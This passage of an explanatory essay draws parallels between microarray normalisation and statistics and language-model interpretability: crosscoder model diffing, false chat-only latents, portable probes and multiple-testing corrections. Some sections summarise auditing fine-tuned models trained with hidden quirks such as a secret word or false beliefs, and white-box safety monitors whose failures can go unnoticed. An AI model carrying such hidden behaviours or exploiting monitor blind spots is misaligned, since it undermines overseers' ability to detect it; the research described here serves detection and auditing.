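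Researchers usually remove this freedom by giving every decoder direction a length of 1. The value then shows how far the latent moves the activation, but it still doesn't measure different properties on a common scale. If the latent for French has a value of 8 and the latent for cooking has a value of 4, the text isn't necessarily twice as French as it is culinary. The French latent's value on one text can be compared with its value on another, because the arbitrary scale is the same in both.

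### M, A and the two dyes

Microarray researchers describe each two-colour spot with two numbers. With R and G as the red and green brightness after subtracting background light,

M = log₂(R / G)

A = ½ log₂(R × G)

M measures the change between the samples, and A measures the overall brightness. The spot in the first section with 8,000 units of red and 2,000 of green has an M of 2 and an A of ½ log₂(16,000,000), which equals log₂(4,000), or about 12.

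If the two dyes behaved identically, a sample compared with itself would give an M of zero at every spot. Smyth, Yang and Speed (2003), in *Statistical Issues in cDNA Microarray Data Analysis*, describe experiments in which a laboratory labels two identical mRNA samples with different dyes and puts both on one slide. The red intensity is often lower than the green. The gap also varies with the spot's brightness and its position on the slide, so subtracting one constant from every M, as most laboratories did at the time, doesn't fully correct it.

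Suppose the median M on a slide is −0.1, but faint spots typically have an M of −0.5 because the red dye's signal is especially weak there. A faint spot with 180 units of red and 256 of green has an M of about −0.5. Subtracting the median leaves −0.4, which looks like a fall of about a quarter in the expression of a gene that probably hasn't changed.

The usual remedy is to plot M against A for all the spots, draw a smooth curve c(A) through the cloud of points, and subtract the curve:

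M′ = M − c(A)

The method for drawing the curve is called lowess or loess. It finds the curve's height at a given spot by fitting a straight line to the spots closest in brightness (the nearest 40 percent, in Smyth and Speed's version), giving little weight to outliers. In the example, the curve is at −0.5 for faint spots, so the corrected M is about zero. Smyth and Speed recommend a separate curve for each pin of the printing robot, which also corrects for differences between regions of the slide. Brightness seems to matter much more than region. *A new non-linear normalization method for reducing variability in DNA microarray experiments* reports that brightness-dependent bias was more than ten times larger than the effects of position.

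A curve can't correct a bias that affects only one gene. For this, laboratories use a dye swap, which means running a second array with the colours reversed. If the true change is *m* and the gene's dye bias is *b*, the two arrays give

M₁ = m + b and M₂ = −m + b

and half their difference is *m*. With readings of 1.3 and −0.7, the true change is 1.0 and the bias is 0.3.

One-colour chips have no second dye, but the chips themselves differ. Bolstad, Irizarry and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of normalization methods for high density oligonucleotide array data*, compared several ways to put them on a common scale. The simplest and fastest, quantile normalisation, did slightly better than the others. It sorts the readings on each chip, averages the lowest readings of all the chips, then the second lowest, and so on, and gives each average back to the array probes that held that rank.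 Here is a case with two chips and three array probes:

| Array probe | Chip 1 before | Chip 2 before | Chip 1 after | Chip 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 200 | 700 | 300 | 600 |
| b | 900 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| c | 500 | 400 | 600 | 300 |

The method treats the difference in b as a difference between the chips because b is the brightest on both. The changes in a and c survive because their ranks changed. A weakness of the method is that an array probe with the highest reading on every chip can never appear to change. Bolstad and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't find it a problem in practice, since a gene's final figure combines several array probes.

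A researcher who reads one network with one dictionary needs none of these corrections, because the same arithmetic produces both readings. Quantile normalisation would do harm by forcing two sets of texts to have equally many strongly active latents, even if one set really had more. The texts themselves can differ, though. A set with more tokens will activate most latents more often, so researchers need to compare rates instead of counts. A set of short texts also has more first tokens, where the enormous values that Delisle and Tan studied often occur. The simplest solution is to leave those tokens out.

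### Readings that are mostly zero

Since a latent is zero on most tokens, the natural ratio is between how often it is active in two sets of texts. If it is active on 40 of 10,000 tokens in one set and 10 of 10,000 in the other, then

M = log₂(40 / 10) = 2

A latent that is active on 4 tokens in one set and 1 in the other also has an M of 2, but this is much weaker evidence of a difference. The average rate, the counterpart of A, is therefore worth reporting next to the ratio.

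If the count in the reference set is zero, the ratio is undefined. Microarray researchers have a similar problem when the background is brighter than the spot, because the corrected brightness is then negative and has no logarithm. Smyth and Speed report that some software produces negative values for 30 percent or more of spots. They don't consider this a great loss, because such spots are usually too faint to show a change.

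For latents it can be a serious loss, because a latent active on 40 tokens in one set and none in the other may be what the researcher is looking for. One fix is to add a small number to both counts, but the choice of number is arbitrary and changes the result. Adding 0.5 gives an M of log₂(40.5 / 0.5), or 6.3, while adding 1 gives 5.4. A plain difference in rates, here 40 per 10,000, avoids this but puts rare latents at the bottom of the list. The best solution is a larger reference set, when more text is easy to get. A latent active on an average of 3 tokens in 10,000 would still have a count of zero in about 5 percent of sets of 10,000 tokens.

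How often a latent is active and how strongly are separate questions, and an average over all tokens mixes them up. Suppose that a latent is active on 40 tokens with an average value of 2 in one set, and on 10 tokens with an average value of 8 in the other. The average over 10,000 tokens is 0.008 in both, so the M of the averages is zero. In fact the latent is four times as common in the first set and a quarter as strong:

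log₂(ratio of averages) = log₂(ratio of rates) + log₂(ratio of strengths) = 2 − 2 = 0

An ordinary microarray can't make this distinction because its sample pools many cells. If a gene's mRNA doubles, every cell may have doubled its output, or twice as many cells may have switched the gene on.

### Choosing the reference

The first kind of reference for a network is another set of texts. Its main advantage is that the network and the dictionary stay the same, so latent 5,012 is the same detector in both readings. However, poorly chosen texts can introduce differences unrelated to the research question. A researcher who compares legal questions with encyclopedia articles to find latents related to legal advice will also find latents for question marks and for the word "I". Medical questions would be a better reference, and matched passages like those of Abdelwahab and colleagues are better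 still.

Biologists have to plan their comparisons in advance. Smyth and colleagues advise comparing two samples directly on the same array instead of comparing each with a common reference sample. If every M has a random error with variance 1, averaging direct comparisons from two arrays gives a variance of ½. Using the two arrays to compare each sample with the reference gives a difference with a variance of 2, four times as large. In a network, comparing through a reference adds no random error, because the reference reading cancels exactly when the researcher subtracts one comparison from the other. A researcher who has stored the readings for fifty sets of texts can therefore compare any two of them later.

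The second kind of reference is another model. This is useful when a developer has changed a model and wants to know what else changed. Most language models begin as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further, for instance to turn it into a chat model that answers questions. Researchers call comparing two such models "model diffing".

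Researchers comparing two models could train one SAE on each, but SAEs trained on the same activations differ in many of their latents even when only the seed changes. It would be hard to tell whether a difference came from the models or from the SAEs. Using one model's SAE on both avoids this problem, but that SAE may have no latents for features that exist only in the other model.

### Crosscoders

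A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of the small model Gemma 2 2B. Both models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations into a single value for each latent *j*:

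f_j = max(0, e_j^base · h^base + e_j^chat · h^chat + b_j)

Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared values (leaving out the constants):

ĥ^base = Σ f_j d_j^base

ĥ^chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat

This is a close counterpart of a two-colour spot, because one detector serves both samples and nobody has to match latents afterwards. The comparison doesn't use the value f_j, which is the same for both models, but the lengths of the two decoder directions. If the base model has no use for a latent, training should shrink its direction there to almost nothing. The relative norm difference turns the two lengths into a number between 0 and 1:

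Δ_norm = ½ (1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖))

For a latent whose directions have lengths of 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, Δ_norm is ½ (1 + 1.5/2), or 0.875. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only at 0.9 or above, base-only at 0.1 or below, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. A value of 0.9 or above means that the direction is at least five times as long in the chat model as in the base model. Doubling f_j and halving both directions leaves Δ_norm unchanged, so the arbitrary scale cancels, as it does with red and green light.

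The shared value also means that if fine-tuning only changes which texts activate an existing feature, the crosscoder can't distinguish this change from a new feature, as the researchers point out.

### False chat-only latents

The original crosscoder keeps the number of active latents low with an L1 penalty, which for each latent is

f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which this penalty can make a feature look new when the base model already had it.

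They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and that the penalty has a weight of 0.6. If the crosscoder rebuilds the feature at strength *s* in a model where its true strength is *t*, the cost is

(t − s)² + 0.6 s

This is smallest at s = t − 0.3, or at zero if t is below 0.3. The crosscoder therefore rebuilds the feature at 0.7 in the chat model and at 0 in the base model, where the weaker version of the feature becomes part of the reconstruction error. Δ_norm is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.85.

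The second is latent decoupling. Suppose that both models have a feature at strength 1. One shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder could instead use two latents, one with a direction of length 1 only in the chat model and one with a direction of length 1 only in the base model. The total penalty would be the same, so it does not push training toward the shared latent. The researchers found pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in exactly the same direction.

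To detect both problems, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and asks how large a multiple β of its chat direction best explains the base model's activations. Minimising the squared error over many texts *i* gives

β^base = Σ f_i (d^chat · h_i^base) / (‖d^chat‖² Σ f_i²)

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β^chat, and the ratio β^base / β^chat should be close to 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and close to 1 for one that both models have equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.3, which is correct. The researchers then repeated the calculation separately on the two parts of the activations, the reconstruction and the reconstruction error. A high ratio for the error suggests shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction suggests decoupling.

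The L1 crosscoder on Gemma had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most failed the test. Many had ratios that overlapped with those of latents the two models plainly shared.

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the highest-scoring latents across a batch of texts, on average 100 per token here. BatchTopK has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. A decoupled pair also uses two of the limited places where a shared latent would use one. This crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents by the 0.9 rule, but most of them were genuine. Of its 3,176 latents with the highest Δ_norm, more passed Latent Scaling than in the L1 crosscoder, however strict the researchers made the test.

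BatchTopK did very well here, even though it was one of the SAE types that missed nearly all the known features in the artificial tests described earlier. The results don't conflict, because those tests measured how many features a dictionary finds, while Latent Scaling measures whether the features labeled chat-only are really chat-only.

The researchers also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added selected chat latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ_norm reduced this difference by 50 percent near the start of an answer, while adding the other half reduced it by 6 percent. With the L1 crosscoder, Δ_norm did not identify the latents that mattered,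 but Latent Scaling identified them almost as well as Δ_norm did with BatchTopK.

Many of the genuine latents are easy to understand. One activates strongly when a user asks the model when it was scared, and much more weakly when the user asks when people are scared. Others respond to false statements by the user, or to particular reasons for refusing a request. But the list of latents is incomplete. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all the crosscoder's latents together.

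### Small changes and unrelated models

Chat training changes a model a great deal, but a developer may be more worried about narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one small topic and sometimes alters its behaviour elsewhere. The changes it makes to the activations are rare and small, so they add little to the reconstruction error, and an ordinary crosscoder uses its limited capacity for shared features instead.

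Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by making the crosscoder predict the difference between the models directly. Let *a* be an activation in the base model and *b* an activation in the fine-tuned one. They reserve a fifth of the dictionary for shared latents and add a term to the training objective that only the other latents, z_Δ, can reduce:

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

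where W_ft and W_base are the two decoders' directions for those latents. Shared features can no longer use up the capacity that the difference needs.

They also chose the training texts to bring out the difference. They took 200,000 general prompts, generated answers to half with the base model and to the other half with the fine-tuned model, and then ran both models on all the answers. This resembles a dye swap in that each model processes both kinds of answer, so a difference between their activations can't come simply from a difference in the text.

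Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known oddities, such as false beliefs or a secret word, and examined only the three latents with the most lopsided directions in each model. Adding or subtracting these latents' directions while the model wrote (steering) brought out or suppressed the trained behaviour. One model had acquired a preference from training on sequences of numbers, and one of its top latents responded to a mixture of cats and game scores. The method did better than earlier ones based on SAEs, but only matched the best method that uses no dictionary. By default, the training texts also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have, but the researchers report that leaving this data out didn't change the results qualitatively.

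Two models from different companies are harder to compare, because their activations may differ in length and they split text into different tokens. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) matched stretches of text instead of single tokens to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Their crosscoder, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves some latents for each model in advance and fixes those latents' directions in the other model at zero.

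In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which existed in only one of the two models, the crosscoder with reserved latents found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one. That is reasonable as long as somebody checks the reserved latents. They are exclusive by construction, and the crosscoder will fill all of them even if the models differ in fewer ways.

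They therefore tested exclusivity separately. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model then judged how similar the effects were. The effects of latents from the reserved places failed to carry over more often than those of a standard crosscoder's most lopsided latents. The reserved latents included several in Qwen for the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder produced only one broad version of the Chinese latent.

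Jiralerspong and Bricken measure lopsidedness with a different formula, the length in one model divided by the sum of the two lengths. For lengths of 2 and 0.5, it gives 0.8, whereas Δ_norm is 0.875, so the same cut-off corresponds to different ratios in the two papers. The 500 latents of the standard crosscoder that were most lopsided towards Llama averaged 0.888, a ratio of roughly eight to one. A latent with that ratio would count as chat-only under the five-to-one rule of Minder and colleagues, yet many latents in this group had effects that carried over to Qwen.

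### When most readings change

A curve through the middle of all the spots on a microarray shows the dye bias only if most genes haven't changed, or if rises and falls roughly balance. In the yeast experiment, the expression of more than a quarter of the genes had at least doubled or halved by the end, but the changes went in both directions, so this assumption of balance was still tolerable. It can fail on small arrays of genes chosen for a particular function. Oshlack, Emslie and colleagues (2007) developed a separate method for such arrays in *Normalization of boutique two-color microarrays*.

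A worse failure occurs when nearly all genes change in the same direction. In *Revisiting Global Gene Expression Analysis*, Lovén, Orlando and colleagues (2012) warned that common assumptions in gene-expression research could lead to misinterpretation. They studied cells that produce either a little or a lot of c-Myc, a protein that many cancers overproduce. The cells with a lot of c-Myc had about two to three times as much total RNA, according to a reanalysis of the data, *The Influence of the Global Gene Expression Shift on Downstream Analyses*. The Scientist reported that microarrays, RNA sequencing and a third common method all failed to show this difference.

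Microarray experiments can hide a rise in the output of almost every gene because laboratories normally put equal amounts of RNA from each sample on the array. Suppose that one kind of cell has 100,000 mRNA molecules and another has 300,000, because almost every gene has tripled its output. One gene has stayed at 100 molecules per cell. In equal amounts of RNA, the genes that tripled make up about the same share in both samples, so their M (the log₂ ratio between the samples) is about zero. The unchanged gene's share has fallen to a third, so its M is log₂(1/3), or about −1.6. The unchanged gene therefore appears to have fallen, and the thousands of genes that rose appear unchanged.

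A laboratory can correct this by adding a known quantity of synthetic RNA, called a spike-in, to each sample in proportion to its number of cells. If it adds 1,000 synthetic molecules per cell, their share also falls to a third in the second sample, so their M is also −1.6. Subtracting −1.6 from every M brings the unchanged gene to 0 and the others to +1.6.

*A field guide for the compositional analysis of any-omics data* describes a standard set of 92 synthetic RNAs that laboratories add to a fixed amount of purified RNA. Spike-ins added this way can't reveal a change in the total, because the calculation doesn't include the number of cells. The method also assumes that the laboratory's chemistry captures synthetic and natural RNA equally well.

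The usual plots don't reveal the problem either. *A complete statistical model for calibration of RNA-seq counts using external spike-ins* applied a standard correction to yeast data with real differences in total RNA between conditions. The correction removed almost all of those differences, and the result looked like a clean experiment. David Orlando, one of the 2012 researchers, told Bioprocess Online (2012) that public databases held more than 750,000 expression datasets. Most lacked cell numbers, so it was unclear whether anyone could recheck them. The later review *20 years of stemness* notes that laboratories still use the old procedures.

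Something similar happened with Gemma. Minder and colleagues noticed that activations were longer in the chat model than in the base model, which moved the whole distribution of Δ_norm towards the chat side. The effect on the categories could be large. If every activation were 25 percent longer in the chat model, a feature that both models used in the same way would have a Δ_norm of

½ (1 + 0.25 / 1.25) = 0.6

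which is the upper limit for shared latents. With any further lengthening, the crosscoder would have no shared latents left near the middle, although nothing specific had changed.

A researcher could scale both models' activations to the same average length before training the crosscoder. This would bring the shared latents back to 0.5, but it would also hide the overall change, just as using equal amounts of RNA does. Hiding it is probably less harmful in a network than in a cell. In Gemma and most other language models, each block rescales the activation before using it, so a uniformly longer activation gives the next block nearly the same input. The extra length still has some effect, because whatever that block adds becomes a smaller part of the total. A cell with three times as much mRNA, by contrast, can make far more protein.

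Measuring the overall factor in a network also doesn't require a spike-in, because the original activations are still available and their average length can be computed in one line of code. It makes sense to report that factor separately, then remove it before comparing individual latents. This works for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which start from the same parameters. The factor means little when comparing Llama with Qwen, because each model's activations have their own scale.

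### Carrying a probe from one model to another

Angles don't depend on length, so they can be compared without a common scale. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses angles to move trained probes between models. An ordinary probe works only on the model it was trained on, because its weights refer to particular entries of that model's activation. A company that replaces its model would normally have to collect labeled examples and retrain every probe.

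The method starts with a fixed list of texts, called anchors, which every model reads. The researchers used 300 for most tasks and 600 for safety monitoring. For a new text with activation *u*, they compute the angle to each anchor's activation *v*:

angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

The probe takes the list of angles as its input instead of the activation. The list has one entry per anchor, whatever the size of the model. The main version joins the activations from all the layers into one long vector before computing the angles, which avoids having to match layers between models.

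A small example shows why this can work. In one model, a text has the activation (3, 4) and two anchors have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines between the text and the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8, so the angles are about 53 and 37 degrees. A second model represents everything in the same way, except that its space is rotated by 90 degrees and the text's activation is twice as long. The text is now at (−8, 6) and the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The angles are the same, but a probe that added the two entries of the text's activation would give 7 in the first model and −2 in the second.

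Real models aren't exact rotations of each other, so Bakker and Louizos tested how well a probe transfers between them. They trained a probe on one model, froze it, and applied it to another, using no labels from the second model. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50 percent. The results below are averages over several models. For the last column, they picked the source probe that had transferred best among the other models.

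| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU exam questions (two options) | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, two options) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe output, BeaverTails prompts | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe output, Toxic-chat prompts | 88.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
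| Whether a solution to a MATH problem will be correct | 77.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

Switching to angles loses very little signal within a model, and most of it remains when moving to another model. The anchors are clearly responsible for this transfer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, so an ordinary probe can run on either, but ordinary probes moved between the two did no better than guessing.

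The anchors don't even have to correspond exactly between models. The researchers hid the anchors' identities and tried to match them from their distances to one another. They matched only 20.7 percent correctly, yet probes that used this matching kept more than 90 percent of their AUROC. A probe seems to rely on the broad arrangement of the anchors rather than on any single one.

Model size can greatly affect how well a probe works. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 94.8 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 96.0 of a probe trained on the large model itself. A developer could therefore run the expensive experiments on the small model. A probe transferred from the large model to the small one scored close to chance, and even a probe trained on the small model scored only 68.2 on it.

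Some failures had no such obvious explanation. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred probe for mathematics scored 52.4, while a probe trained on that model reached about 78, so the information was there but in an arrangement the transferred probe couldn't use. Bakker and Louizos suspect that the model's mixture-of-experts design may contribute, although probes for the exam-style questions transferred to it well. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored close to chance, which accounts for much of the low average in the table.

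AUROC also makes the transfer look better than it would be in use. A safety monitor can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms, and at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the transferred probes lost more of their advantage. A failed transfer can also go unnoticed, because a frozen probe produces scores on any model. To check whether the scores are meaningful, the developer needs some labeled examples from the new model, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

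## Testing thousands of features without being fooled by chance

Even a fair comparison produces meaningless differences when it covers thousands of detectors. Suppose that a researcher compares two sets of texts and tests each of 32,768 latents for a difference. The usual result of such a test is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of text don't really differ. Many fields call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If no latent really differs, about 5 percent of them will pass anyway:

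32,768 × 0.05 ≈ 1,638

Among 1,638 latents, a few will probably have labels that fit, by chance, whatever the researcher hoped to find. Microarray researchers had to solve this problem early, and most of their solutions work on latents with little change.

### Choosing an error rate

The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 32,768 latents, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000015. This keeps the probability of any false positives below 5 percent, but it discards many real differences. A researcher who plans to check the results can usually accept some false positives if their share is known.

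The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control it. The researcher chooses an acceptable FDR, q, and sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. The researcher then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most (k/m) × q, and declares the first *k* results positive.

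Suppose that ten latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and that q is 0.10:

| Rank *k* | p-value | Limit | Meets its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | no |

The last four miss by even more, so five latents pass. Bonferroni at 0.05 has a limit of 0.005 and passes two latents, the same number it would pass at 0.10.

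The procedure works because ten latents with no real difference would produce about 10 × 0.030 = 0.3 p-values of 0.030 or less. Five latents have p-values that low, so the estimated share of false positives is 0.3/5, or 6 percent. A p-value can pass without meeting its own limit. If the three smallest were 0.001, 0.025 and 0.026, the second would exceed its limit of 0.02 but still pass because the third meets its limit of 0.03.

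The FDR describes the whole list, and the evidence is weaker for results at the bottom than for those at the top. The same rate may not hold for a selection from the list. If 500 latents pass at an FDR of 10 percent, about 50 may be false. If a researcher then picks the 20 whose labels mention deception, more than two of those may be false.

### Shuffling the arrays

A p-value depends on a model of the noise, and microarray noise is hard to model. Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, estimated the noise from the data. They took two lines of human cells, exposed part of each to radiation, and extracted RNA four hours later. They split each of the four samples in two and put each half on its own array, for a total of eight arrays with about 6,800 genes each.

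They gave each gene *i* a score:

d_i = (I_i − U_i) / (s_i + s₀)

I_i and U_i are the gene's average readings with and without radiation, and s_i measures how much its repeated readings vary. The small constant s₀ stops genes whose s_i is tiny by chance from dominating the list.

If radiation had no effect, the labels "irradiated" and "unirradiated" would be arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the eight arrays into two groups of four should give similar scores. The researchers used the 36 divisions that put two arrays from each cell line in each group, so that differences between the lines would cancel. At one threshold, 46 genes passed with the real labels, and an average of 8.4 passed across the 36 divisions. The estimated FDR was therefore 8.4/46, or 18 percent. The 36 divisions include the real one and the same division with the labels swapped, so the true rate is probably somewhat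 lower.

They estimated the error rate of simpler rules in the same way:

| Rule | Genes selected | Estimated false | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, at the threshold above | 46 | 8.4 | 18% |
| At least a twofold change | 348 | 283.1 | 81% |
| At least a fourfold change | 35 | 29.3 | 84% |
| Twofold change in at least 12 of 16 pairings of arrays | 38 | 22.8 | 60% |

Requiring a larger change didn't help, because most genes are only weakly active and their readings are so noisy that large ratios often arise by chance. The yeast researchers had also counted a twofold change as a response, but their error rate may have been lower because many yeast genes really did respond. Tusher and colleagues used an older laboratory method to check 11 of the genes their score had picked, and the results disagreed with the score on only one.

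No genes passed the Bonferroni correction in this experiment. Either none or 300 passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, depending on how the researchers defined the p-value, because a p-value from 36 divisions can only be a multiple of 1/36. Researchers who study networks can avoid such coarse p-values by using more texts. Ten texts on each side allow 184,756 divisions.

### Borrowing information from other genes

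With few arrays, a gene's readings can agree closely by luck, which makes a small change look highly significant. The constant s₀ is one remedy. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, derived a more systematic one, which became part of the widely used software package limma. It moves each gene's variance towards a typical value estimated from all the genes:

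s̃² = (d₀ s₀² + d s²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s² is the gene's own variance, *d* is its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent differences between the gene's readings), and s₀² is now the typical variance. The weight d₀ is larger when the genes' true variances are more alike.

One of Smyth's examples compares normal zebrafish with zebrafish that have a mutation in the gene BMP2. It used four arrays, so *d* is 3. The data gave a typical variance of 0.0509 with a weight of 4.17, for a total of 7.17 degrees of freedom. One spot had an average M (the log₂ ratio between the samples) of 1.09 and a variance of only about 0.003. Its ordinary t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error, was 39.1, well above the values of 20 to 24 for the two BMP2 spots. The formula raises its variance to

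(4.17 × 0.0509 + 3 × 0.003) / 7.17 ≈ 0.031

and its t-statistic falls to 12.4. The two BMP2 spots then take the top two places, followed by the two spots for a gene that BMP2 is known to control.

The correction matters less with more samples. In Smyth's second example, which had 16 mice, the typical variance had a weight of 3.7 and the gene's own variance had a weight of 14, and every method ranked the same eight genes highest. A researcher with thousands of documents doesn't need the correction. It could help when comparing, say, four models fine-tuned one way with four fine-tuned another, because each model counts as a single sample.

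### Knockoffs for latents

Many latents are correlated, so a latent irrelevant to the question may differ between two sets of texts only because it is correlated with a relevant one. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) accounted for this with a statistical method called knockoffs. The goal was to find which latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, carry information about whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

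A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same average, spread and correlations with the other latents. The researcher generates it without looking at the labels, so it can't contain any information about them beyond what the real latents already contain. For a single latent *x*, measured in standard deviations from its average, the recipe is

x̃ = (1 − s) x + √(2s − s²) u

where *u* is fresh random noise from a bell curve and *s* is between 0 and 1. The two parts have variances of (1 − s)² and 2s − s², which add up to 1, so the copy varies as much as the original. At s = 0.95, the largest value Enkhbayar allowed, the copy is almost pure noise.

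With several latents, the copies must also reproduce the correlations, which limits *s*. If two latents have a correlation of 0.9, *s* can be at most 0.2, so each copy has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original and is hard to tell apart from it. Enkhbayar used one value of *s* for all the latents, so a single pair of near-duplicates weakens the test for every other latent.

The next step fits one classifier to the real latents and the copies together. Each latent gets the statistic

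W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

A latent that adds no information about the label should beat its copy half the time, so for such latents positive and negative values of W are equally likely. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method selects latents with W of at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest value for which

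(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The SAE had 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. The method selected 129 of them at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

Choosing the 512 latents by activity doesn't bias the test, because the choice doesn't use the labels. Microarray researchers often make a similar choice, dropping genes that no array detected. *Effects of filtering by Present call on analysis of microarray experiments* divided arrays into groups that should not have differed. Undetected genes made up 37 percent of all genes but 43 percent of the false positives, and in the real comparison, dropping them raised the number of significant genes at each FDR. Dropping a gene that is silent in every sample usually loses nothing, but a rarely active latent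 may be what a safety researcher is looking for. The method never tested the other 32,256 latents. One of the three highest scores belonged to a latent active on only about 5 percent of the sentences, so a rarely active latent can be relevant. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss important rare features.

The bell curve is a more serious problem. A latent's value is never negative and is often exactly zero, while its copy takes positive and negative values and is almost never exactly zero. The classifier might therefore give more weight to one than the other for reasons unrelated to sentiment, which would violate an assumption behind the 10 percent guarantee. An easy check would be to shuffle the sentiment labels and repeat the whole procedure many times. If the guarantee held, no more than a tenth of the shuffles would select any latents.

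The test can't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that about 75 percent of the tested latents "represent noise or spurious correlations". A latent that detects French or courtroom scenes may be real but have no bearing on whether a review is positive. If two latents both respond to praise, either one adds little once the classifier has the other, so the method may select neither. A latent with a weak but real connection to sentiment may also fall short with only 4,096 sentences. The five latents with the most negative scores aren't "actively misleading", since the method relies on chance producing such scores. The result does support the claim that a good share of the most active latents carry information about sentiment, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

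### What counts as one sample

All these methods assume that the researcher has counted the samples correctly. This is easy to get wrong with tokens, because a document about football mentions football many times. If a latent is active early in the document, finding it active again later adds little information.

Suppose that each document has *m* tokens and that two readings from the same document have a correlation of ρ. The variance of an average over all the tokens is then larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

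1 + (m − 1) ρ

With 20 documents of 1,000 tokens each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 51. The 20,000 tokens carry about as much information as 390 independent ones, and the true standard error is about seven times what a calculation that treats the tokens as independent gives. A difference that seems to be seven standard errors from zero is therefore only about one standard error from zero.

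*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* tested how Geneformer's latents respond when a laboratory suppresses a particular gene. For each suppressed gene, the study compared readings from 20 cells with readings from 100,000 positions in untreated cells. Geneformer reads about 2,000 genes per cell, so 20 cells yield about 40,000 positions. If, as its description suggests, the test counted each position as a sample rather than each cell, its p-values were far too small. The study also required a minimum effect size, which probably removed many of the trivial differences.

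A simple solution is to average the readings within each document or cell before testing, or to shuffle whole documents instead of tokens. The right unit also depends on the claim. Several answers to the same prompt sample only that prompt's answers, and a hundred prompts from one template may provide little evidence about other templates. If the claim is about what a training method does to models, the unit is the trained model, however many tokens each one processes. Tusher and colleagues had the same limitation, because their eight arrays came from only two cell lines. Their 18 percent describes how reliably those two lines responded and can't be extended to human cells in general.

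### Batches of text

Laboratory readings also depend on who prepared the samples, on which day, and with which supply of chemicals. Biologists call these differences batch effects. *Revisiting batch effect correction* notes that even identical blood samples can give substantially different readings in different batches. If a laboratory processes all the healthy samples on Monday and all the diseased ones on Tuesday, it can't separate the effect of the disease from that of the day.

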